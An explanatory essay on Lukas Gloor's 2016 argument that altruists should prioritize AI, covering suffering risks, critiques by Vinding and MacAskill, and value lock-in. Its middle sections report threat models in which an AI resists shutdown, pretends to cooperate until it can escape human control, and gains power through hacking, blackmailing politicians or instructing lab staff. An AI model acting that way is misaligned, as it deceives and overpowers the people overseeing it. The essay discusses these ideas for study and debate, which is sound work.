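# Lukas Gloor's "Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence" and the risk of suffering in AI futures

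## The essay's origin and the moral ideas behind it

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is an essay about what people who want to do good should work on. Lukas Gloor wrote it for the Foundational Research Institute, a small research group that looked for ways to prevent suffering in the far future. Gloor argues that anyone who wants to improve the long-run future should focus on futures shaped by smarter-than-human artificial intelligence, because such an AI would keep its goals longer and control far more matter and energy than any human institution. Those futures could bring a vast utopia, human extinction or suffering on an astronomical scale, so he thinks they should be a priority both for people who mainly want to prevent suffering and for those who mainly want to secure a very good future.

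Gloor advises judging charitable projects by their long-term consequences, and above all by the difference they could make to a world that AI controls. He does not ask everyone to become an AI researcher. He dates the essay's first draft to November 2016, and Pablo Stafforini's bibliographic entry gives 7 December 2016 as the publication date.

### The institute and Gloor's sources

The institute was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, the institute began in July 2013, when Brian Tomasik, an essayist who then worked at Microsoft, ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Its parent, a Swiss charity called the Effective Altruism Foundation, had run projects in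 global health and animal welfare before it turned to suffering caused by AI.

The foundation moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019, and on 6 March 2020 it renamed the institute the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name confusing and grandiose for such a small group, and noted that British law protects the word "institute". Staff also kept "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics associate the word with charity or activism on present-day causes. At the end of 2021 the foundation transferred the work to an independent British charity, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page.

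Tomasik had published essays on utilitarianism since 2006, and in 2013 he wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. His later article on what AI implies for future suffering is the first item in Gloor's list of further reading. In September 2016, two months before Gloor's essay, David Althaus and Gloor published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk". Althaus and Gloor complained that people who discuss humanity's future tend to ask only whether we will die out or build a utopia. They thought hardly anyone was working on the possibility that humanity survives into a future with a great deal of misery.

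Gloor took much of his account of AI itself from other writers, as he says in his acknowledgements. He names in particular Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI; Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014); and the blogger Scott Alexander. Gloor's main addition to their case is the weight he gives to suffering.

### What counts as an s-risk

Althaus and Gloor define s-risks, short for suffering risks, as risks of "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance relative to expected future suffering, which is calculated by weighting the suffering in each possible future by that future's probability and adding the results. The calculation includes only suffering that people can still influence.

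The threshold therefore depends on how much suffering is expected in total. If that total is a billion times all the suffering in Earth's history, an event a thousand times as bad as that history would fall short. The event would probably have qualified under an older definition, which required severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding everything that has happened on Earth so far. Knutsson (2025) still uses that definition in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. The relative wording may be later than 2016, because the institute last edited the paper in August 2019, and Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* that they were preparing a new definition centred on the outcomes with the highest expected badness.

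An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any event that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups an empty universe with a universe full of misery, although many moral views rank them far apart.

Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings make up one in ten billion of the population, so civilisation has lost almost none of its potential and the event is not an existential catastrophe. But 10²⁵ is roughly a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived, so the event is an s-risk. A sudden and painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An AI that killed everyone and then filled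 space with suffering minds would count as both.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

How much those 10²⁵ beings should weigh against ten billion times as many happy ones depends on one's ethics. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, and people hold these views for different reasons. Some judge actions by their results and give suffering more weight than happiness. Antifrustrationists think a frustrated preference is bad but see no gain in creating a new preference and then satisfying it. Others hold that it is wrong to create a miserable person but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one.

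In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. He calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. An upside-focused view mainly recommends securing very good outcomes, such as a long-lived civilisation with enormous numbers of flourishing people.

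Whether someone is downside-focused depends on their factual beliefs as well as their values. Somebody who weighs happiness and suffering equally could still be downside-focused if she thinks that utopia is fragile and that dystopia can come about in many ways. Gloor guessed that a future with near-maximal happiness is about 40 times less likely than the broad range of futures in which civilisation spreads through space with much less happiness. He also thought that futures with almost nothing but suffering were very rare.

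Upside-focused critics object that happiness and suffering are, in a relevant sense, symmetrical. On their view, a person who would forgo vast numbers of happy lives to prevent some suffering gives up too much. According to Gloor, people with downside-focused views reply that these critics are too willing to leave people in extreme suffering, or to accept such suffering for the sake of a greater good. This reply is weak because it sets one intuition against another and gives critics who don't share the downside-focused intuition no reason to change their minds.

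Althaus and Gloor's argument to believers in symmetry starts from a person's exchange rate, which is how much happiness she thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. By her own standards, preventing extinction is good only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that rate. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, someone whose rate is 10 to 1 should count the mere continuation of the future as a gain, while someone whose rate is 1,000 to 1 should not.

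Althaus and Gloor grant that, if one gives extreme happiness and extreme suffering equal weight, the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above one, perhaps well above. They reject the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in conversation, because nobody knows enough about the far future to be that confident. They add that very few people were trying to prevent terrible outcomes, and that avoiding whole classes of these may be easier than achieving something as specific as a utopia. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can accept all of this. It gives her a reason to put some effort into s-risks, but hardly a reason to put them first, since she still thinks more happiness than suffering is at stake.

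### Two futures at ten per cent each

Gloor compares two futures to show why downside-focused people should care more about averting the worst futures than about perfecting ordinary ones. In "business as usual", life on Earth carries on indefinitely as it is now. Some people stay in extreme poverty, many are ill, factory farms remain open, and most wild animals die before they can reproduce. In "astronomical suffering", civilisation spreads through space, and 90% of an immense population lives with suffering of medium intensity, 10% with strong or unbearable suffering, and there is little or no happiness. Gloor gives each future a probability of 10% and assumes that both last equally long.

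Now imagine two projects. One turns every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. The other lowers the probability of astronomical suffering by a single percentage point, from 10% to 9%, and puts business as usual in its place. Write *B* for the suffering in a business-as-usual future and *A* for the suffering in an astronomical one. Gloor gives no formula, but the arithmetic is short:

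- The paradise project removes 0.10 × *B* of expected suffering.
- The one-point reduction removes 0.01 × (*A* − *B*).

The one-point reduction does more good if *A* is more than eleven times *B*. A population spread over many star systems would far exceed that. If *A* is a million times *B*, the reduction prevents about 100,000 times as much expected suffering as the paradise project would if it succeeded perfectly.

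Gloor stipulates the probabilities, and he says that business as usual is an unlikely future he chose for illustration. The comparison also assumes that somebody knows how to shift the risk by a whole percentage point, but a much smaller shift would be enough. With *A* at a million times *B*, a shift of one part in ten million would already match the paradise project. A stronger objection is that people may not be able to tell which actions shift the probability in the right direction.

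The calculation counts only suffering, so it applies only to people with downside-focused values. On many upside-focused views, even a perfect Earth is worth little compared with a paradise spanning many galaxies, and people who hold these views would put their effort into closing that gap. Gloor illustrates the disagreement with a flawed paradise in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are constantly miserable. An upside-focused person ranks that future close to the best possible. A mildly downside-focused person ranks it about level with business as usual, and a strongly downside-focused person considers it well on the way to astronomical suffering.

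### Suffering weighed against extinction

On a downside-focused view, extinction is far from the worst outcome, because an extinct civilisation cannot spread suffering into space. Gloor estimated a probability of roughly 80 to 93% that a catastrophe from engineered disease or nuclear war would only delay space settlement. Preventing such catastrophes therefore makes settlement, and any suffering it brings, somewhat more likely. He concluded, without much confidence, that this work is unpromising by downside-focused standards and may even be slightly harmful. He also wrote that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks, and should look for ways to reduce suffering that people with other values can support.

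Knutsson, a philosopher in Stockholm and a former researcher at the institute, reaches a related conclusion without adding up suffering. He asks who bears a risk, who gains from it and whether the people exposed to it have agreed. In his view, a driver rushing an injured stranger to hospital can justifiably put pedestrians in slightly more danger to spare the stranger chronic pain. It would be unjustifiable to drive that way only to increase someone's pleasure, because the pleasure is a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad.

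Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives resembles the drive for pleasure. Future beings would face a risk of extreme suffering and cannot consent to it. If things went badly, the victims would not be the individuals who would have enjoyed the good outcome, since a different future would contain different people. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or bring about a valuable future should generally keep to measures that also lower, or at least do not raise, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

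Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, though he says his analysis does not merely apply that doubt. The analysis relies heavily on the principle about pure benefits, which also counts against having children, since no child consents to being born and every birth carries some risk of a terrible life. Knutsson may accept this implication, as he remarks that never creating a being is an exceptionally effective way to spare it disaster. People who think it is normally fine to have children will probably want a weaker principle.

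### An essay for both camps, and its revision

Gloor's summary recommends thinking about AI both to suffering-focused altruists and to people who hope to realise the best possible futures, and he returns to the prospect of utopia near the end. The 2016 essay therefore does not rest on any of these moral views. Both groups can agree to focus on AI but disagree about what to do, since suffering-focused altruists want above all to keep it from going horribly, while the others want above all to make it go as well as possible.

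The essay already had this double address before its last dated revision, in August 2019. Magnus Vinding's 2018 critique, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an older version paragraph by paragraph, and the summary in that version is the same. The changes are in the part on suffering. The later version adds "for good or for evil" to Gloor's claim that an AI settling space would increase computation by an astronomically large factor, and "though probably also happy minds" to a warning about minds that suffer. It also adds to a passage on sentient workers that they could feel happiness as well as suffering.

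That part still concluded that most expected suffering lies in futures where superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly smarter than human experts in virtually every respect, colonises space. The current text calls the institute "CLR", the initials of a name it adopted only in March 2020, so there was also at least one later edit.

The additions fit the guidelines that Gloor had written with Vollmer and two other colleagues in March 2019. The four asked people who write about future suffering to be charitable and balanced, to promote compromise, and to make sure that no reader comes away thinking about causing extinction. They feared that a reader who became convinced the future would be bad, and who felt free to act alone on that belief, might turn to violence. In return, Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project asked writers on existential risk to give more attention to suffering-focused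 concerns, in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, awarded the foundation $1 million in the same year.

Knutsson (2019) criticized the arrangement for discouraging writers from defending pessimistic views in public, and suspected that it was connected to the grant. Vollmer and colleagues had written that they were not asking anyone to lie or distort their views, and that honesty should take priority wherever it conflicts with cooperation. The Effective Altruism Foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. Its review of 2019 describes the guidelines but doesn't mention Gloor's essay. The guidelines may have prompted the new phrases about happy minds, but this is a guess based on the dates and on Gloor's involvement in both the guidelines and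 the essay.

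## Why the essay says AI futures should come first

Gloor's advice to both moral camps depends on a factual claim, that AI offers more influence over the long-run future than anything else does. He uses "AI" for artificial general intelligence, a system that can expertly pursue almost any goal, and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that the Center on Long-Term Risk now hosts, his argument comes to six premises:

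1. People could plausibly build human-level AI this century.
2. Humans are not at the peak of possible intelligence, so machines could go far beyond them.
3. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence may be fast, because AI could help to improve AI.
4. Greater intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
5. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources, most of which are in space.
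6. A superintelligence's goals are therefore the most stable lever on the future, and the futures it controls carry the highest stakes.

Vinding's critique disputes nearly all of this. Gloor does not appear to have published a reply to it.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Gloor took his dates from a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. Gloor put the chance that machines overtake human intelligence this century above 15%, "even under highly conservative assumptions". If machine learning stalled, he thought engineers might still succeed with whole brain emulation, copying a brain's pattern of computation onto a computer. They could then copy emulated researchers, speed them up and set them to work on AI.

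Vinding replies that many people doubt such emulation is possible. He also calls the survey question vague. It asked about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, but people move into new professions as machines take over old ones. That is a fair point about the survey, but his examples of what computers could not do in 2018 are outdated. They included holding a meaningful conversation and learning from a few examples, and AI now does both.

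Some forecasts now give much shorter timelines than Gloor's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

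Others expect a longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that an expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. That matches Gloor's survey, but the panel answered a different question, which was when AI would outdo the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The 2050 date may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, even less. Gloor's 15% looks low on any of these forecasts.

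### Cognitive skill and the power to achieve goals

Vinding mainly objects that Gloor uses "intelligence" in two senses. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it is almost true by definition that the most intelligent agents will shape the future. But Gloor's reasons for expecting superhuman AI mostly concern cognitive skill. Gloor notes that computer signals travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, a computer can fill a warehouse, and engineers can copy and edit software.

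Getting things done takes more than skill of this kind. Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power plants would produce no more energy. Most machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. He credits humanity's success to hands, voices, upright walking and a huge stock of shared tools, as well as to brains.

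Skill alone doesn't give an AI power, so Gloor also argues that a superintelligence could use people and their machines. It could earn money online, break into computer systems, blackmail politicians or email instructions to laboratory staff. These are possible routes to power, but they don't show how far an AI would get before somebody stopped it.

Vinding also doubts that there is much room to improve on the best humans at many tasks, citing chess as an example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a beginner scores about 800, the best human in history reached 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. The champion is therefore much closer to perfect play than to the beginner. However, under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points higher than an opponent wins about 98% of the available game points, so the champion could still lose almost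 every game against perfect play.

### How fast the step beyond could be

Gloor thinks an AI slightly above human level could improve its own design, and that the improved version could do so again. He says nobody can rule out a jump from subhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence in less than a year. He calls this speculative and says the transition could instead take years or decades.

Vinding answers that computers have helped to design better computers for decades without an intelligence explosion. He adds that hardware progress also depends on mining, transport, factories and money, and that a team of sped-up geniuses would not make mining much faster. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he says that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

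METR's estimate is evidence against part of this. If AI has already sped up one company's AI research by more than half, then machines that improve machines can cause acceleration. But we can infer little from it about mines and factories. AI could become far more skilled within a year or two while the physical economy grew at about its usual pace, in which case Gloor would be right about AI's abilities and Vinding about the physical economy.

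Gloor's conclusion can hold even if the transition is slow, because a superintelligence that took thirty years to develop would still have goals that matter. Speed matters more to his scenario in which a single AI gets too far ahead for anyone to stop.

### Whether one system could overpower the rest

Gloor uses the example of a superintelligent spam filter to explain why an AI might want to overpower people. Its only goal is to minimise the number of spam emails. It may understand that people object to being killed, but killing everyone who could send spam would serve its goal. Making it smarter would give it better ways to reduce spam, but no reason to care about anything else. Gloor concludes that superintelligent AI will be indifferent to our well-being unless its designers deliberately give it values like ours.

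Vinding asks what "by default" means here, since companies work hard to make software do what people want. He thinks future AI is much more likely to serve humans faithfully and disregard every other being, with catastrophic results. This is a good objection to the word "default", but Gloor's argument requires only that some of the companies' efforts fail. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make sure it has the goals they intend.

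In Gloor's story, almost any goal gives an AI reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue that goal. The AI also has reason to seek resources beyond Earth, because it can usually achieve more with more resources and Earth has only a tiny fraction of those within reach. Gloor expects powerful AIs to be maximisers, which never count a goal as achieved. Such an AI might use a whole galaxy's computing power to raise its confidence that it had succeeded from 99.99% to 99.991%. It would have to escape human control before it could settle space, and Gloor suggests that it might pretend to cooperate until it was strong enough to win.

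Vinding sees no reason why one AI should become stronger than everything else put together. He argues that other teams would have systems nearly as good, and that people could build specialised software to fight a rogue AI. He says Gloor's reasoning does not justify putting the chance of such a takeover above, say, one in a thousand.

The closest thing to an answer from Gloor's side predates the critique. In 2017, Gloor and Tobias Baumann, who had commented on drafts of the essay, published a conversation that touched on Vinding's views. One of the two men argued that a quick takeover becomes more likely as technology advances, because better tools multiply the advantage of being smarter than one's competitors. Vinding (2017) replied in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* that a more advanced society would also contain stronger rivals, have more technology for an AI to master,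 and know more about AI's dangers. Both effects seem real. Which is larger probably depends on how far ahead the leading AI gets before others catch up, which nobody knows.

Gloor's definition of AI includes AI "distributed over several interacting systems", perhaps combined with biotechnology, so it does not require a single winner. Vinding says this comes close to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone defends a modest claim under criticism and otherwise relies on a bolder one. The modest claim is that beings we would recognise as human won't run the far future. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that this would be true even if humans stayed in charge and gradually replaced their brains with implants and other technology. The bolder claim is that one AI, or a few, will rule with a fixed goal.

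Vinding's charge is partly fair. Gloor's claim about stability works best for a singleton, a decision-making agency so powerful that it has no real competitors, and he says in a note that there is a strong case for concentrating on singletons. If many AIs compete, altruists have no single goal to influence. But those AIs could still determine how much suffering the future contains, so the charge is a weaker objection to the claim that AI futures deserve a great deal of attention.

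### How long an AI's goals would last

Nobody can predict the next thousand years in detail, so Gloor recommends influencing decision-makers who will still be there to respond to events. The US Constitution, for example, has had influence for more than two centuries. The League of Nations failed to prevent a war, but its founders helped shape the United Nations. Gloor calls AI "the ultimate lever" of this kind because a superintelligence might stay in control for millions or billions of years. It would also protect its goal, because changing it would nearly always make the current goal less likely to be achieved. Without such an AI, he expects the good we do today to "dilute" as societies change or collapse.

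Researchers now call this possibility value lock-in, meaning that the goals that govern the future stay the same for a very long time. Vinding doubts that an AI's goal would be so stable. He argues that a highly capable AI would need many parts with their own subgoals, which could eventually override the original goal, much as competing drives do in people. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that competition and gradual shifts in influence would make AIs' values drift even if their makers tried to protect them.

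Gloor also assumes that an AI has a goal function, an explicit measure of success like the one in a chess program. Developers of current language models don't write down a final goal like this. They train a model on text, examples and feedback, often guided by a written set of principles, and this produces a bundle of dispositions that further training can change. Gloor's argument that an AI would guard its goals applies to one that plans far ahead, has a settled aim and understands that training could change that aim. Future models may be like that, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

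Lock-in could also happen because people want it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcement of it as its goal.
2. It gives this AI authority over military and police robots.
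3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. This step is a direct answer to the worry that an AI's subgoals will take over. MacAskill has two separate answers to Hanson's point about competition. The dominant power may have no competitors left, or defence may become so much easier than attack that rivals can't dislodge one another. He thinks the second might be true of star systems. Leaders would not need a permanent method at the start, because ten secure years might be enough to arrange twenty more, and those twenty enough to arrange forty.

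MacAskill's example supports Gloor's view that an AI future could stay on one course for an extremely long time, but in it the AI enforces what powerful people have already chosen, so it matters who holds power when the technology arrives. The example also weakens Gloor's claim that the effects of AI work last while those of all other work become diluted. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have extremely lasting influence if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal values into institutions that AI enforces.

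MacAskill is also more cautious than Gloor about how much is at stake this century. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would be an enormous change, but most of the variance would remain. Some kinds of stability can also be good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note in *AGI and lock in* that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive in the long run.

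### Probability, stakes and tractability

Gloor argues that AI futures have the highest stakes and also offer the most stable way to influence the future. He says an AI would settle space faster and more efficiently than humans could, and would turn more matter and energy into computation. Vinding thinks humans with advanced tools could do just as much. This objection matters most to the question of where the suffering would occur.

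Even if Gloor is right about the stakes, they don't settle what altruists should work on. He gives no formula, but his conclusion needs something like this:

impact = probability of the scenario × stakes × the change we can make × how long the change lasts

Consider two projects with invented numbers, purely as an illustration. One aims at an AI future with a probability of 0.1 and stakes of 1,000,000, and it can shift one millionth of those stakes. The other aims at a more ordinary future with a probability of 0.9 and stakes of 100, and it can shift one thousandth. If both changes last equally long, the last factor drops out:

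- AI project: 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1
- Ordinary project: 0.9 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.09

The AI future has ten thousand times the stakes, but the AI project's impact is only slightly larger, at 0.1 compared with 0.09 for the ordinary project. If the AI project's effect were 0.8 millionths instead of one millionth, its impact would fall to 0.08, below the ordinary project's. Nobody can estimate such a small effect to within 20%, and a hundredfold error would not be surprising. However, differences in how long the effects last could favor the AI project. If nine-tenths of the ordinary project's effect faded, its impact would drop to 0.009.

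The ranking therefore depends largely on tractability, meaning how much difference extra effort can make, and Gloor argues least on this point. He cites the physicist Leó Szilárd, who lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs before anyone had built one, as evidence that early preparation is "far from hopeless". He also argues that politicians, scientists and companies neglect the far future. Neglect may mean that easy opportunities remain, but altruists would still have to work out which actions would help. Gloor leaves open whether they should try to affect AI directly or work on something broader.

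MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, shows how much this gap can matter by comparing the value of preventing a near-total loss of the future's value with that of improving the future we get if we avoid one. In his illustrative numbers, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding such a loss, in which case the future is 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk would gain 2% of the best feasible future's value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. Although the second gain is 36 times as large, MacAskill puts the two problems only "in the same ballpark" because he doesn't know how tractable improving the surviving future is.

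He is even more doubtful about s-risks. He estimates that bad things like suffering should get four to ten times the weight of good things like happiness, but he suspects that work on very good futures is generally the higher priority, partly because s-risks are so hard to reduce. Someone with strongly suffering-focused values would not accept those weights, but would still face the difficulty of reducing s-risks.

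### Vinding's multiplication and the Pascalian objection

Vinding ends by treating Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps, which he doesn't list, and multiplying their probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps holding.

| Probability given to each step | All eight together |
|---|---|
| 0.93 to 0.99 (Vinding's guess at Gloor's view) | about 0.77 |
| 0.75 | about 0.1 |
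| 0.5 | about 0.004 |
| 0.01 to 0.4 (Vinding's own view) | about 0.00000004 |

He says he picked the numbers more or less at random for illustration, though their range roughly reflects what he thinks each of them believes. He concludes that even someone much closer to Gloor's view, who assigns 0.75 to each step, should not let these AI scenarios dominate her priorities.

That doesn't follow, because a 10% chance is not low enough to defeat an argument from stakes. Suppose effort is equally effective in the example's two futures. At a probability of 0.1, the AI project does about 1,100 times as much good as the other, and at 0.004 it does 44 times as much. Only Vinding's own figure makes the other project better. He gets that figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one specific story, including one step to which he gives 1%. If Gloor's conclusion doesn't need that step, perhaps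 because several AIs could share control or the transition could be slow, the figure is a hundred times too low.

Someone could still defend the argument at a probability of 0.00000004 by claiming that more is at stake. Gloor cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our galactic supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ humans per second. Critics call such appeals to huge stakes Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile. If large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability, anyone can dictate what others should do by thinking up a large enough number.

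Gloor replies that AI is "not a frivolous thought experiment", one that would need new physics to raise the stakes. Smarter-than-human AI and space colonization both fit the known laws of nature, and he would be very surprised if either proved impossible. Vinding objects that a Bugatti in the Stone Age would also have fitted the laws of nature, and he's right that being physically possible doesn't make something likely. Gloor's own estimate of 15% is a better answer because it is far too high to count as Pascalian, and forecasts from 2026 strengthen that answer.

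But 15% is the chance that such an AI arrives, and an altruist also has to ask how likely her work is to change what it does. If we read the one millionth in the example as that chance, her overall odds of making a difference are one in ten million. People do vote at odds like these, but unlike a voter, someone who tries to influence a superintelligence may not know which side she is helping.

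## How AI futures could contain suffering on a cosmic scale

An altruist needs some idea of where the suffering in an AI future would come from to know which side she is helping. Gloor's essay describes four sources, all involving an AI that settles space, which it would have a reason to do with almost any goal.

### Four sources of suffering

Settling space takes a lot of complicated work, so the AI would build workers, which would need to be intelligent and able to learn. Gloor thinks sentience, the capacity to feel, goes along with intelligence and learning, so some of the workers might suffer. If the AI's makers had given it no concern for suffering, it would have no reason to prevent this.

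The link between learning and feeling is the weak step. Gloor cites a paper by Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike that defines happiness for a learning program, roughly, as doing better than it predicted. A program could meet that definition without feeling anything. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give a better argument. Pain guides behaviour, and since it evolved, it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore build workers that feel pain.

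These workers might feel little pleasure to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and so build skills and friendships. Negative emotions could therefore be useful to an AI that needed obedient workers, while positive ones might be of little use.

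However, evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, while an engineer designing a mind from scratch has more options. Gloor (2016) writes in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that it is unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that experience only greater and lesser pleasure, which he calls "gradients of bliss". If such minds worked as well as minds that feel pain, an AI would not need suffering workers, though an AI indifferent to suffering might build them anyway.

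An AI could also fill space with minds on purpose. According to *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, utilitarians at AI companies hope for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. An AI with this goal might misjudge how its creatures feel, or value their existence without caring about their experiences. Even a tiny error rate would matter, because one star could support 10²⁵ minds, according to an estimate cited by Sotala and Gloor. If one in a billion of those had a miserable life, that would be 10¹⁶ miserable minds around that star, roughly a hundred thousand times the number of humans who have ever lived.

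The third source is simulation. An AI might simulate evolution on many planets with different starting conditions to learn how common intelligent aliens are and whether they tend to build AIs of their own. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them would suffer hunger, disease and fear, and each run could repeat millions of years of wild-animal suffering. Bostrom calls this kind of harm to simulated minds "mindcrime". The term would also cover an AI that simulates people to study their psychology and then deletes them.

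Whether simulations would contain suffering depends largely on their level of detail. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and an AI might learn what it wants from models too coarse to contain a mind. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni replies that finer simulations would give more accurate forecasts, so many kinds of civilization would have an incentive to run them. These civilizations might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate, or just to save effort.

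Finally, two expanding civilizations might meet and fight. Gloor says little about this beyond noting that the front would be vast and that at least one side might contain many sentient minds. Later work focuses more on threats. An AI could create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to extract concessions from an opponent that cares about suffering. DiGiovanni argues that even rational AIs could end up in such a conflict, for the same reasons that states sometimes go to war when both would have been better off with a deal.

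### Three ways to get the AI's goals wrong

Gloor's report *Suffering-focused AI safety*, finished five months before the essay, sorts bad outcomes by how far the AI's makers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended.

| Outcome | The AI's goals | How suffering could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI with bad goals | What its makers intended | It ignores animals and unfamiliar digital minds, punishes people its makers hate, or gives every person a galaxy to rule without restrictions |
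| Near miss | Almost what its makers intended | It fills space with creatures in conditions that it wrongly treats as good for them |
| Uncontrolled AI | Something its makers did not intend | It creates sentient workers and simulations because they are useful, or fights other AIs |

Controlled AI could cause suffering even if its makers meant well. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI designed to maximise happiness minus suffering. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out workers that suffer, because designing happier ones would take too long. Gloor suggests that if the AI compromised with people who care most about suffering, it might avoid most of this harm and lose at most about 15% of the happiness.

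Uncontrolled AI is a different problem because its goal probably has nothing to do with sentient beings. It would cause suffering through what it builds to achieve that goal. Gloor therefore concludes, using an idea he credits to Carl Shulman, that an AI with a modest goal could be worse than one with a limitless goal.

Suppose that two AIs each control a million star systems. One has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Every system it uses for simulations is a system it can't turn into paperclips, so it will run only the simulations that increase the total number of paperclips. The other AI's only goal is to protect a single paperclip. It can guard the paperclip from one system and use the remaining 999,999 to simulate possible threats. Even a minute gain in safety would justify this, since its goal gives it no better use for the other systems.

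The comparison assumes that the protector never decides its paperclip is safe enough. It also leaves out the workers that the maximiser would need in every system it converts. Gloor's own caveat is that a protector might be easier to bargain with. It could agree to make paperclips for the maximiser in return for something it wants, which would leave it less room for simulations. The argument is still useful because it shows that an AI with unambitious goals isn't necessarily safe. Gloor worried in particular about AIs that care only about their own reward signal, since they would behave much like the protector.

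Sotala and Gloor also consider suffering that a superintelligence could prevent. Competition might force civilizations to use whichever minds work hardest, even if those minds are miserable. Sadists might get technology that lets them repeatedly torture and heal a victim. A compassionate AI with no real competitors could stop both. Sotala and Gloor conclude that s-risks are comparable to extinction in probability as well as severity, but the possible mechanisms and historical precedents they cite only make s-risks credible and don't show that they are as likely as extinction.

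A later classification, which DiGiovanni credits to Tobias Baumann, sorts s-risks by intention:

- **Incidental** s-risks are side effects. Suffering workers and simulated animals belong here, as would wildlife that settlers spread to other planets.
- **Agential** s-risks are deliberate. They include sadism, revenge and threats between AIs.
- **Natural** s-risks involve no agent. Animals may already be suffering on other planets, with nobody able or willing to help them.

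This classification separates harms that need different remedies. An AI that causes suffering by accident might stop if it had an easy alternative, but a sadist wants the suffering itself, and a blackmailer wants the leverage it gives.

### Whether a computer could suffer

Most of this suffering depends on artificial sentience, meaning that minds running on computers can feel. The main exceptions are war and the spread of wildlife, since biological beings can suffer in both.

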